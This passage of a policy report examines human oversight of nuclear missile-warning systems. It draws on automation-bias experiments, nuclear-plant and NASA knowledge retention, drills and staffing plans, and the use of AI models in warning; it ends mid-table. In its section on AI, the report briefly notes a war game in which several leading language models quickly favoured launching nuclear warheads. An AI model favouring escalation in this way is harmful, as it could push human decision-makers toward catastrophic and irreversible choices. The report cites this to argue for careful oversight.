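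Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. How often they did so after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, measured by familiarity, experience and two quiz questions.

| Measure of AI background | Chance of changing the answer at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
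| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. Skill at the task also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

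The curve measures how often people changed their minds, not how often those changes were mistakes, so a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or just stubbornness. But among people who had done badly in practice, the share of relevant changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased, which points to better judgement.

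The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 out of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The average person got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, where chance would give 50, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

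In the same task, participants compared the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail with a guide, gave an answer, received advice and then gave a final answer. Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could tell from the picture whether the AI was right.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice from AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
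| Changed answer after advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was fully tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

The paper's summary statistics give higher rates for changing an answer, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

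The main result is that the public switched to wrong answers more often than the cadets did. The percentages in the table seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. In rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes, age and sex. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 and 4.4 to 12.1, do not overlap.

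Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If first answers were about as accurate as those in the practice rounds, wrong advice changed the minds of roughly 35 per cent of these people in the public sample and 11 per cent among the cadets. The real gap between the two groups may therefore be wider than the published one.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 per cent of them, would produce about 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis has 1,592. If matching rounds were included, someone who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count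 as averse to algorithms.

The most encouraging result is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while in the public sample many more agreed than disagreed.

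Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more common. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The analysis adjusts for that skill, but five practice rounds measure it only roughly.

The experiment also differed greatly from work in a command post. It was a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, and none of the cadets had yet served as an officer. The time limits created some pressure, but nobody was in danger and no commander was waiting for an answer. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, which a duty officer usually cannot do. The design could not measure omission errors, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

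### A thousand warnings

Suppose an air-defence system produces 1,000 warnings, of which 990 are false and ten are real. Four crews handle the same warnings.

| Crew | Warnings overridden | False alarms caught | Real attacks wrongly dismissed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every real attack | 900 | 900 | 0 | 910 |
| Overrides nine in ten at random | 900 | 891 | 9 | 892 |
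| Dismisses every real attack | 900 | 890 | 10 | 890 |
| Dismisses every warning | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 990 |

The first three crews all override 90 per cent of warnings, but one stops every real attack and another stops none, so the override rate is a poor measure of how well a crew judges warnings. The share of correct decisions is no better, because the crew that dismisses every warning scores highest, at 99 per cent, without looking at a single display.

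Judging a crew means measuring the share of false alarms it catches and the share of real attacks it dismisses, then deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. The first crew still fires at 90 targets that are not attacking. That might be tolerable if most of them are ghost tracks over empty desert, but not if they are airliners. In a nuclear system, confirming even one false alarm could be worse than any other outcome in the table.

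The history of nuclear false alarms has the same gap. Stanislav Petrov was right to reject the alarm of 1983, but an officer who rejected every alarm would have been right too. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were also false, so they show that officers could recognise a false alarm but not whether they would have recognised a real attack, which only exercises can test.

### Rare errors from reliable machines

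People have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system works well. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit can become "learned carelessness".

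Experts can do badly when a machine gives them wrong advice after a run of good advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

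A more accurate machine is usually still the better choice. If a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its operator catches 80 of them, 20 remain. If a better machine makes one error in 1,000 cases and its operator has only a one in five chance of catching it, an average of 0.8 errors remain.

The danger is assuming that the operator will stay as alert as before. In the earlier illustration of a limit on accidental launch, false attack data appeared three times a year and the duty officers missed 1 in 100. Suppose engineers cut the false data to once every three years, and the officers, seeing so few, begin to miss 9 in 100. As many false warnings would get past them as before, but anyone who used the old miss rate would think the system nine times safer.

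One possible way to keep operators alert is to show them extra errors. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Practice alarms in a separate simulator avoid that problem, as well as accidents like the one in November 1979, when a simulated attack got into the live warning system.

### Time pressure, effort and explanations

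*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the effect of time pressure on 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. They had limited time for half of the images.

A common way to measure reliance in this kind of task is the weight of advice:

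weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight people give to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards it, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a pathologist's first estimate is 30 per cent, the AI's is 50 and the pathologist's final answer is 40, the weight is 0.5. That weight is generally reasonable when the advice is honest and independent of the first estimate, but people typically give outside advice a weight of only about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure.

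The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A duty officer is more likely to check a sensor reading that is already on the screen than one they have to telephone for.

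Results are mixed on whether explanations from the machine make checking easier. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested new ways of showing people the steps an AI agent had taken to complete a task. With the final design, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

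In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a similar study of 36 people, participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the agents' results, but not the ones that would have exposed the defects. An officer would make the same mistake by checking four displays fed by the same computer.

There is less evidence from nuclear crises themselves. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and others played through a simulated crisis with AI tools. Participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already believed and dismissed it when it did not. The workshop did not measure how often this happened. If real officers behave the same way, a false alarm would be most convincing during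 a crisis, when they already expect an attack.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person overseeing a machine must meet. The experiments test them very unevenly.

| Condition | What it means | What the experiments test |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | The person can take an action that makes a real difference | Very little, since participants could nearly always reject the advice |
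| Access to the relevant facts | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the remedy | Most of what they measure |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it through, without exhaustion or wandering attention | Partly, through missed events |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim | Very little |

These four conditions come from philosophy, law, psychology and computer science, not from a trial showing that people who meet them all do better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the conditions for effective oversight as "yet to be understood". But the list is useful for finding what an overseer lacks. In June 1980, for example, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command could get the facts within minutes but had no power under the rules to hold back the alert.

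*Don't blame me* (2026) is one of the few experiments to vary people's power to act. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns how people felt, not how well they performed, but it suggests that taking away someone's power to act may also weaken their sense that they understand the situation.

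Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. People who do such work every day may lose motivation and stop trying.

Sterz and colleagues also warn that people may be more careful when they know they will have to explain a decision, but that if they must file a report every time they override the machine, they may let an output stand even when they think it is wrong. The students and cadets in these experiments risked nothing by disagreeing with a computer, but Petrov got a reprimand over his log even though he was right.

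## Keeping the knowledge needed to override a system over decades

The experiments measured how well people judged a machine on a single day, but a launch system needs people who can judge it for decades. Most of its builders will retire long before it is taken out of service. The United States first fielded its Minuteman III missile in 1970 and still relies on it. NORAD's main computer was fairly new during the false alarms of 1980, but Hart and Goldwater found that its design dated from 1968 and that some messages could still pass through a 20-year-old device.

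Nuclear power stations have the same problem. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that a plant running for 40 years or more will probably outlast the careers of its staff and its designers. The nuclear industry and NASA have tried several ways of keeping expert knowledge available, usually after an accident showed it was missing.

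### An engineer in the control room

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. A misleading gauge reading also made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed.

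The reactor's designers already knew about this danger. Eighteen months before the accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, then warned colleagues that another crew might cut off the cooling. By the time of the accident, the company had not passed the warning on to its customers.

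The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring a shift technical adviser at every plant. Advisers had an engineering or science degree, or equivalent training, and had studied how the plant behaves in an accident. They helped the crew work out what was happening in an emergency and studied what had gone wrong at other plants. They did not operate the controls, so they could stand back and question the crew's explanation.

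An adviser had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. That is fast enough for many reactor accidents. But in Blair's timeline for a missile attack, the duty officers have finished their assessment by minute 4, so a warning centre would need its adviser in the room.

The NRC had adopted the separate post as a short-term measure. In 1986 it encouraged plants to combine the adviser's post with that of a senior operator, who supervises the crew, according to *Issue 175*, the NRC's later review of shift staffing. Combining the posts made sense because a supervisor with an engineering education has the authority to act on their own diagnosis, while a crew may not listen to an adviser who has never run the plant. A separate adviser may also have little to do for years.

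But the combined post removes the person who can look at the problem afresh. The supervisor is busiest during an emergency, when the crew most needs an adviser, and may already be committed to the wrong explanation. At Three Mile Island, the person who ordered the leak stopped had not spent two hours believing that the valve was shut. The combined post would be even worse in a warning centre, where the duty officer must already spend part of a three-minute assessment talking to other command posts.

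### The design authority

An adviser on shift can know only what someone has recorded. In 2003 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19) that each company running a nuclear plant have a design authority to keep such records. This named body would keep full knowledge of why the plant was designed as it was and approve every change to it.

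The group saw that a company taking over a new plant receives manuals, calculations and safety documents, but much of this specialised knowledge stays with the designers, some of whom will merge with other firms or disappear. The design authority can therefore assign parts of the plant to "responsible designers", usually the original suppliers. Unlike ordinary subcontractors, they have a formal duty to keep their knowledge and skills up to date. The design authority keeps overall responsibility and must know enough to understand the designers' work.

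The IAEA group listed what the design authority needs to know, including the reasons for the design, the research behind it, the assumptions about how people would operate the plant, and the calculations, which someone must be able to repeat. The group considered the power to reject a change especially important. It also wanted operators to plan for the loss of a responsible designer.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has turned these ideas into questions for its inspectors. Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant and should report to the company's board. Inspectors check whether the authority has successors for specialists whose jobs nobody else can do, and whether it could still get a designer's knowledge if the designer went bankrupt or was taken over. They also check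 that designers and plant staff cannot bypass the authority by dealing with each other directly.

A design authority can reject a change to the plant, but ONR expects it to have the power only to recommend that operations stop. The plant's managers can reject that recommendation, although there should be a procedure for settling the disagreement. A similar arrangement would suit a warning system. Its design authority could refuse to let a faulty program into service, while the duty officers and their commander would still decide what to do about an alarm.

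In Britain, a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence acts as design authority for nuclear warheads and submarine reactors, separately from the companies that run the sites. It does not cover the computers that warn of an attack, but its existence shows that secrecy does not rule out a design authority.

### What forgetting costs

By 2023 the IAEA was advising nuclear plants on how to recover design knowledge they had lost. Its *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* gives examples of the consequences of losing it. At one plant, engineers replaced equipment that switches emergency cooling to backup power. The new parts took more than 140 milliseconds to switch instead of 100, and failed their start-up test. Nobody had used the plant's records of earlier trouble with switching times or checked that the new parts matched the original performance.

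In another case, a plant could no longer buy its original alarm meters, and the new specification separated the alarm from the indicator. When staff adjusted the indicator, the level that set off the alarm no longer changed with it. Each decision probably looked reasonable to someone who did not know why the old meter worked as it did.

Recovering lost knowledge is expensive and often fails. The IAEA says that operators have abandoned such projects or cut them back sharply because they underestimated the work, and that an attempt at complete reconstruction will probably fail. Suppliers may have no financial reason to help with equipment they stopped selling years ago.

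The best-known example of lost knowledge in nuclear weapons is Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more of the material. By then, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009, the nuclear weapons agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The problems added $69 million to the cost and delayed the work by at least a year.

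Better records would have helped but might not have been enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the warhead, later explained that the new material did not match the old even when workers followed the historical process. One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded that or told their successors.

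Warning systems can contain unknown dependencies too. A new computer might process signals faster than the old one, removing a delay that another program depended on. The only protection is to test the new equipment against the old while both still exist, with people present who know how the old system behaved.

### An engineering authority that can refuse

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

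NASA had also lost touch with some of its experts. Boeing had recently moved the job of estimating debris damage from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. An assessment in October 2002 had predicted that the move would make flights riskier until the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects their computer model was meant for, but nobody in Houston asked the more experienced team for help.

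The people with the knowledge still worked at Boeing, and there were days in which to call them. A warning centre could make the same mistake if its officers have never met the experts on its list and feel awkward about disturbing them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and for any waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for Flight International. The shuttle had 4,222 parts or functions in the most critical categories, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

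The board based its recommendation partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run its reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit body that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The rockets it worked on failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial rockets.

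These comparisons are encouraging but weak evidence. The board chose organisations that it already regarded as successful, and commercial rockets may have been newer or cheaper. NASA's history is better evidence of how such independence weakens. Congress ordered separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and NASA created another after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. In 1990 congressional auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the projects they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that this was still true in 2003.

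After the Columbia accident, NASA created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer and gave named engineers the power to approve or refuse waivers. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of this authority to the engineering organisations at the field centres. Engineers could still take a disagreement to the administrator through a formal process.

Before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might again come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely. NASA's top leadership had heard the independent engineers' objections, which had not happened with Columbia, but the engineers could not stop the launch.

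Similar authority could apply to a warning system before it goes into service. An independent engineer could have objected when the Soviet military put Oko on duty too early, or when the Americans opened the Thule site without tracking radars. Delaying Oko, however, would have left the Soviet Union with less warning of an attack. A commander might reasonably accept the risk of using a faulty system, but should have to put the reasons in writing and set a date for fixing the fault.

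### A test facility away from the live computers

NORAD got separate computers for testing only after tests on its live computers had led to the false alarms of November 1979 and 6 June 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Off-Site Test Facility gave engineers a complete computer centre, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, in which to develop and test changes to hardware and software. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two. The facility began limited work on 29 September 1980, and NORAD expected it to be fully working by March 1981.

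The separation makes a simulated attack much less likely to reach a command post by accident. A copy of the system also helps preserve expertise. Engineers can feed it recordings of old alarms, break parts on purpose, and see what the duty officers would see. New staff can learn the system by trying to make it fail, as Apollo's controllers did when they worked through every program alarm.

A copy of the live system is useful only while the two match. The senators found that a typical upgrade to the warning system took five to seven years, partly because the military had to follow the same purchasing rules for warning computers as for payroll computers. If the live system changes and the copy has to wait for separate funds, engineers will be testing an outdated version. The design authority should therefore refuse any change to the live system that the test facility has not received first.

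### Drills that the crew does not expect

Officers get little practice at spotting a false alarm from annual exercises, because they know an exercise is under way. An unannounced drill would show how they react on an ordinary night. Airports already do something similar. Some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notify the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was not real.

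Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that passive monitoring is not enough when a machine does most of the work, and that commanders should build in fixed points at which people must review what it is doing. They also want decision records that others can audit. They offer no data, but drills could test whether the reviews work.

Surprise is dangerous in a missile-warning system, because escaped test data are harmless only if the other command posts expect a test, as they did in March 1980. A safer drill would keep most of that protection by surprising only one crew:

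- A second crew takes over the live watch in another room, without the first crew knowing.
- Technicians disconnect the first crew's outgoing lines and switch its displays to data from the test facility.
- Every other command post knows the time of the drill and has an open telephone line to the person running it.
- The crew learns that it was a drill as soon as it has given its assessment.

Suppose a centre runs ten such drills a month, and one in 1,000 escapes into the live system. That would cause an outside alarm about once every eight years. If false attack data appear three times a year, and the drills cut the share that officers fail to recognise as false from 9% to 1%, they would prevent about one such mistake every four years. An escaped drill would be easier to stop than an ordinary fault, because the person running it would know at once what had happened. The drills are worthwhile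 on these figures, but if one in 100 escaped, they would cause more than one outside alarm a year, and the centre should stop them.

The other danger is that officers will assume every alarm is a drill. Half the drills should therefore simulate real attacks, and the centre should count dismissing one as a failure, just as it does accepting a false alarm. Officers would then do best by checking the sensors each time rather than guessing whether the alarm is a drill.

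### Near misses, postings and contracts

Real faults also provide practice if someone records them. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data generated by its computers. If a rule had required an engineer to explain each case, the investigation might have begun with the brief flash of false data on 28 May, six days before the bombers started their engines.

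A database is little use unless people read it. NASA recorded foam strikes in its main problem database only if managers had declared them anomalies, which hid how common the strikes were. Its system for sharing lessons was voluntary, and engineers used it only occasionally. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this with the Navy's reactor programme, which had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident even though that accident had nothing to do with reactors.

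People also need to stay long enough to use what they learn. If officers take a year to become proficient and move on after three, a third of the crew is still learning at any given time. A six-year posting cuts that to a sixth. Hawley found that the Army moved Patriot operators on too soon. The armed forces rotate officers for good reasons, including promotion and wider experience, so longer postings will work only if staying in a warning centre does not damage an officer's career.

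Some knowledge will always belong to contractors. A retained contract pays a company to keep named people and records available after delivery, instead of moving the people to new projects. ONR wants such contracts to let the customer inspect whether the designer still has the necessary skills. Without that check, a company could keep collecting the fee after its last expert retired.

### Designers, outsiders and fail-safe reviews

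People who built a system may be reluctant to admit that it has failed, and they have more reason to defend it when a new contract depends on its reputation. Ford Aerospace, however, did blame a chip in its own equipment in 1980.

Outsiders do not have this conflict of interest, but a visiting commission can read the procedures, interview the staff and still miss a fault that only a programmer would recognise. During an alarm, designers are more useful, and the officers can test their advice against the sensors. Afterwards, independent engineers should lead the investigation, with the designers answering questions and supplying records.

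The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed country to hold regular "fail-safe reviews", comprehensive and independent studies of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

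Such a review can find problems that no single design authority is responsible for. In 1980, Strategic Air Command required officers to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. An engineer checking the computers might have ignored this rule because it was not a technical fault, but a reviewer who followed an alarm from the sensor to the runway would probably have asked why the duty officer had no choice.

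Governments choose the reviewers for a fail-safe review and keep most of the findings secret, so the public cannot tell whether anything changed. A review every few years also goes out of date as the software changes. Reviews would work better if each began by checking what happened to the previous review's recommendations.

### An illustrative staffing plan for one warning centre

The following plan is for a hypothetical command post that receives missile warnings and has five crews of duty officers. The times come from Blair's timeline for an attack from Russia.

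| Who | Where | How soon they must answer | How the centre tests them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two duty officers | At the consoles | Within 3 minutes | Two surprise drills per crew each month, half of them simulating real attacks |
| One warning engineer | In the same room | Within 1 minute | The same drills, scored separately |
| Sensor staff | At each radar and satellite ground station, on an open line | Within 30 seconds | One surprise question every shift |
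| One design engineer on call | Near a secure telephone | On the line within 5 minutes, with advice within 8 | One surprise call a month, using a fault from the test facility |
| Contractor specialists for each major part | At their own offices, under retained contracts | By telephone within 1 hour, at the test facility within 4 | A hidden fault to find in the test copy each year |
| Head of the design authority | Outside the centre's chain of command | Within 24 hours, to approve repairs | An outside fail-safe review every five years |

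The warning engineer does the shift technical adviser's job and should know which displays share a computer and which sensors are independent. The engineer can declare a data source unreliable, after which that source may not trigger automatic action on its own. The engineer cannot cancel an alarm that other sensors support, so a mistaken or disloyal engineer could remove one piece of evidence but could not dismiss an attack. The duty officers and their commander still assess the warning.

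Filling one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each engineer spends 1,000 of those hours on shift, the centre needs nine engineers for each post. They spend the rest of their time at the test facility, working on the software and studying past faults, much as Petrov did. This work is the plan's main protection against the loss of skill that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails.

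Six design engineers take turns on call, a week at a time. At the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year, each would get about 13 real calls a year, enough to stay familiar with the officers and the system. They can be employees or contractors, but none should be responsible for winning new work for a supplier.

The drills would reveal a bad crew quickly but take years to show that the crews are good. Five crews would together face 60 simulated false alarms and 60 simulated attacks a year. As a rule of thumb, if nobody makes a mistake in n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. After a perfect year, the centre could say that its officers accept fewer than 1 in 20 false alarms. To show that they accept fewer than 1 in 100, it would need 300 tests without a mistake, which would take five years, and some of the officers would have left by then.

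If the nine warning engineers and six design engineers each cost $300,000 a year, together they would cost $4.5 million a year. Fogbank's problems added $69 million to the cost of one warhead programme, which would pay for these engineers for about 15 years. The test facility, the second crew for drills and the contractors would cost extra.

With this staff, SAC's command post would probably have handled 3 June 1980 differently. Its display first showed missiles at 02:25. By 02:26 the warning engineer could have seen that no sensor had reported a launch and declared NORAD's messages unreliable, and the officers would not have had to send the bomber crews to start their engines at 02:27. If called at once, a design engineer could have given advice by 02:33, six minutes before the Pentagon convened its first conference. The engineer could have told the officers that NORAD's line tests and attack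 reports used the same format, though not which chip had failed.

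## When part of the system is an AI model

NORAD's engineers could explain the false messages of June 1980 because people had designed the message format and written the software. An AI model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so nobody can look up why it classifies one signal as a missile and another as sunlight. The people who know the model best are also likely to work for a private company that sells mainly to civilians.

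### What is in use and what is planned

By late 2026 the US armed forces used AI widely, though mostly outside the nuclear chain. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. One nuclear use they mention is protecting command networks from hackers.

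Missile warning is semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it was likely to be a missile.

A more ambitious plan was still at the bidding stage in September 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software to combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence into one picture of missile threats. The software must produce this picture within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst or straight into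 automated workflows. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the software must work with degraded data and keep several years of records. Neither report connects the software to nuclear launch decisions, but a tool that tracks missiles for air defence could later supply information to a nuclear command post.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the Pentagon is also bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which try to predict a launch and prevent it. The article is openly critical, and its examples of success come from conventional operations in Venezuela and Iran. If such predictions reached a president, they would be harder to override than a warning. A prediction can't be checked against satellite or radar data, because there is no missile yet to detect, and if the president strikes first, nobody may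 ever find out whether the prediction was right.

The Pentagon says it is not considering any policy that would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). AI could still influence the advice a president hears. The same story mentions a war game at King's College London in which several leading language models quickly favoured launching warheads. A war game is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis, but anyone using a model to prepare advice would need to know about that tendency.

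### What an expert can find out about a model

When a trained model is wrong, there is usually no single faulty part, because the error comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusted together. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers told a federal court in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. The lawyers were defending measures against Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. But they accepted that it applied to every "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

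Investigators in 1980 could not make NORAD's chip fail again in tests, but a stored model will usually repeat its output if engineers give it the same input and settings. They can then remove one sensor's data at a time and see when the answer changes. This might show that the model relied on a satellite and ignored a radar that had detected nothing, though not why it had learned to do so. Engineers could prepare such tests in advance and run them in seconds during an alarm, but interpreting the results might take days.

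They can also measure how often a model makes mistakes. The California court describes how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of people and with earlier results. Realistic test cases are hard to find for missile warning. The people who assemble them can overlook a rare event, as Oko's designers did, so a model that correctly classifies ten thousand recorded launches could still mistake the Moon for a missile.

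Updates cause a different problem. According to the California court, a deployed Claude model cannot change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model to replace it. While one version is in service, a duty officer can learn how it behaves. When the next version arrives, some of that knowledge no longer applies, even if the screen looks the same.

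Officers would have little time to relearn when to distrust the model after each change. At the 1979 rate, a centre that changed models every six months would see about 39 possible threats with each version, or about eight for each of its five crews. Eight cases are far too few if the model is wrong one time in a hundred.

Keeping the same model for decades would avoid this, but sensors and enemy missiles change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington remarked that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It would be better to run the new version beside the old one for several months without acting on the new version's output. The officers could study the cases where the two disagree, since that is where their experience is most likely to mislead them.

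Software that merges all the data into one display can also hide the evidence officers need most, because it has to resolve disagreements between sources before the officer sees them. In June 1980, officers could see that the display and the sensors disagreed. If an alert gives only a 94 per cent confidence score, the officer cannot tell whether every sensor agrees or one strong signal has outweighed a radar that detected nothing. An officer would need to know the model as well as Petrov knew Oko to recognise when 94 per cent was implausible.

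### Why a model should not count as a second source

An AI model cannot provide the second detection that dual phenomenology requires, because it is not a sensor. If it detects a launch in satellite data, the warning still depends on the satellite. If it combines satellite and radar data, an officer who counts both its output and the radar's has counted the radar twice.

The earlier method for weighing alarms can show how much this matters. Suppose a satellite raises an alarm, and a model then examines the same data. The model accepts 99 out of 100 of the satellite's alarms when the attack is real, but also 10 out of 100 when the alarm is false.

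| What the officer learns | Chance of a real attack, calm year | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
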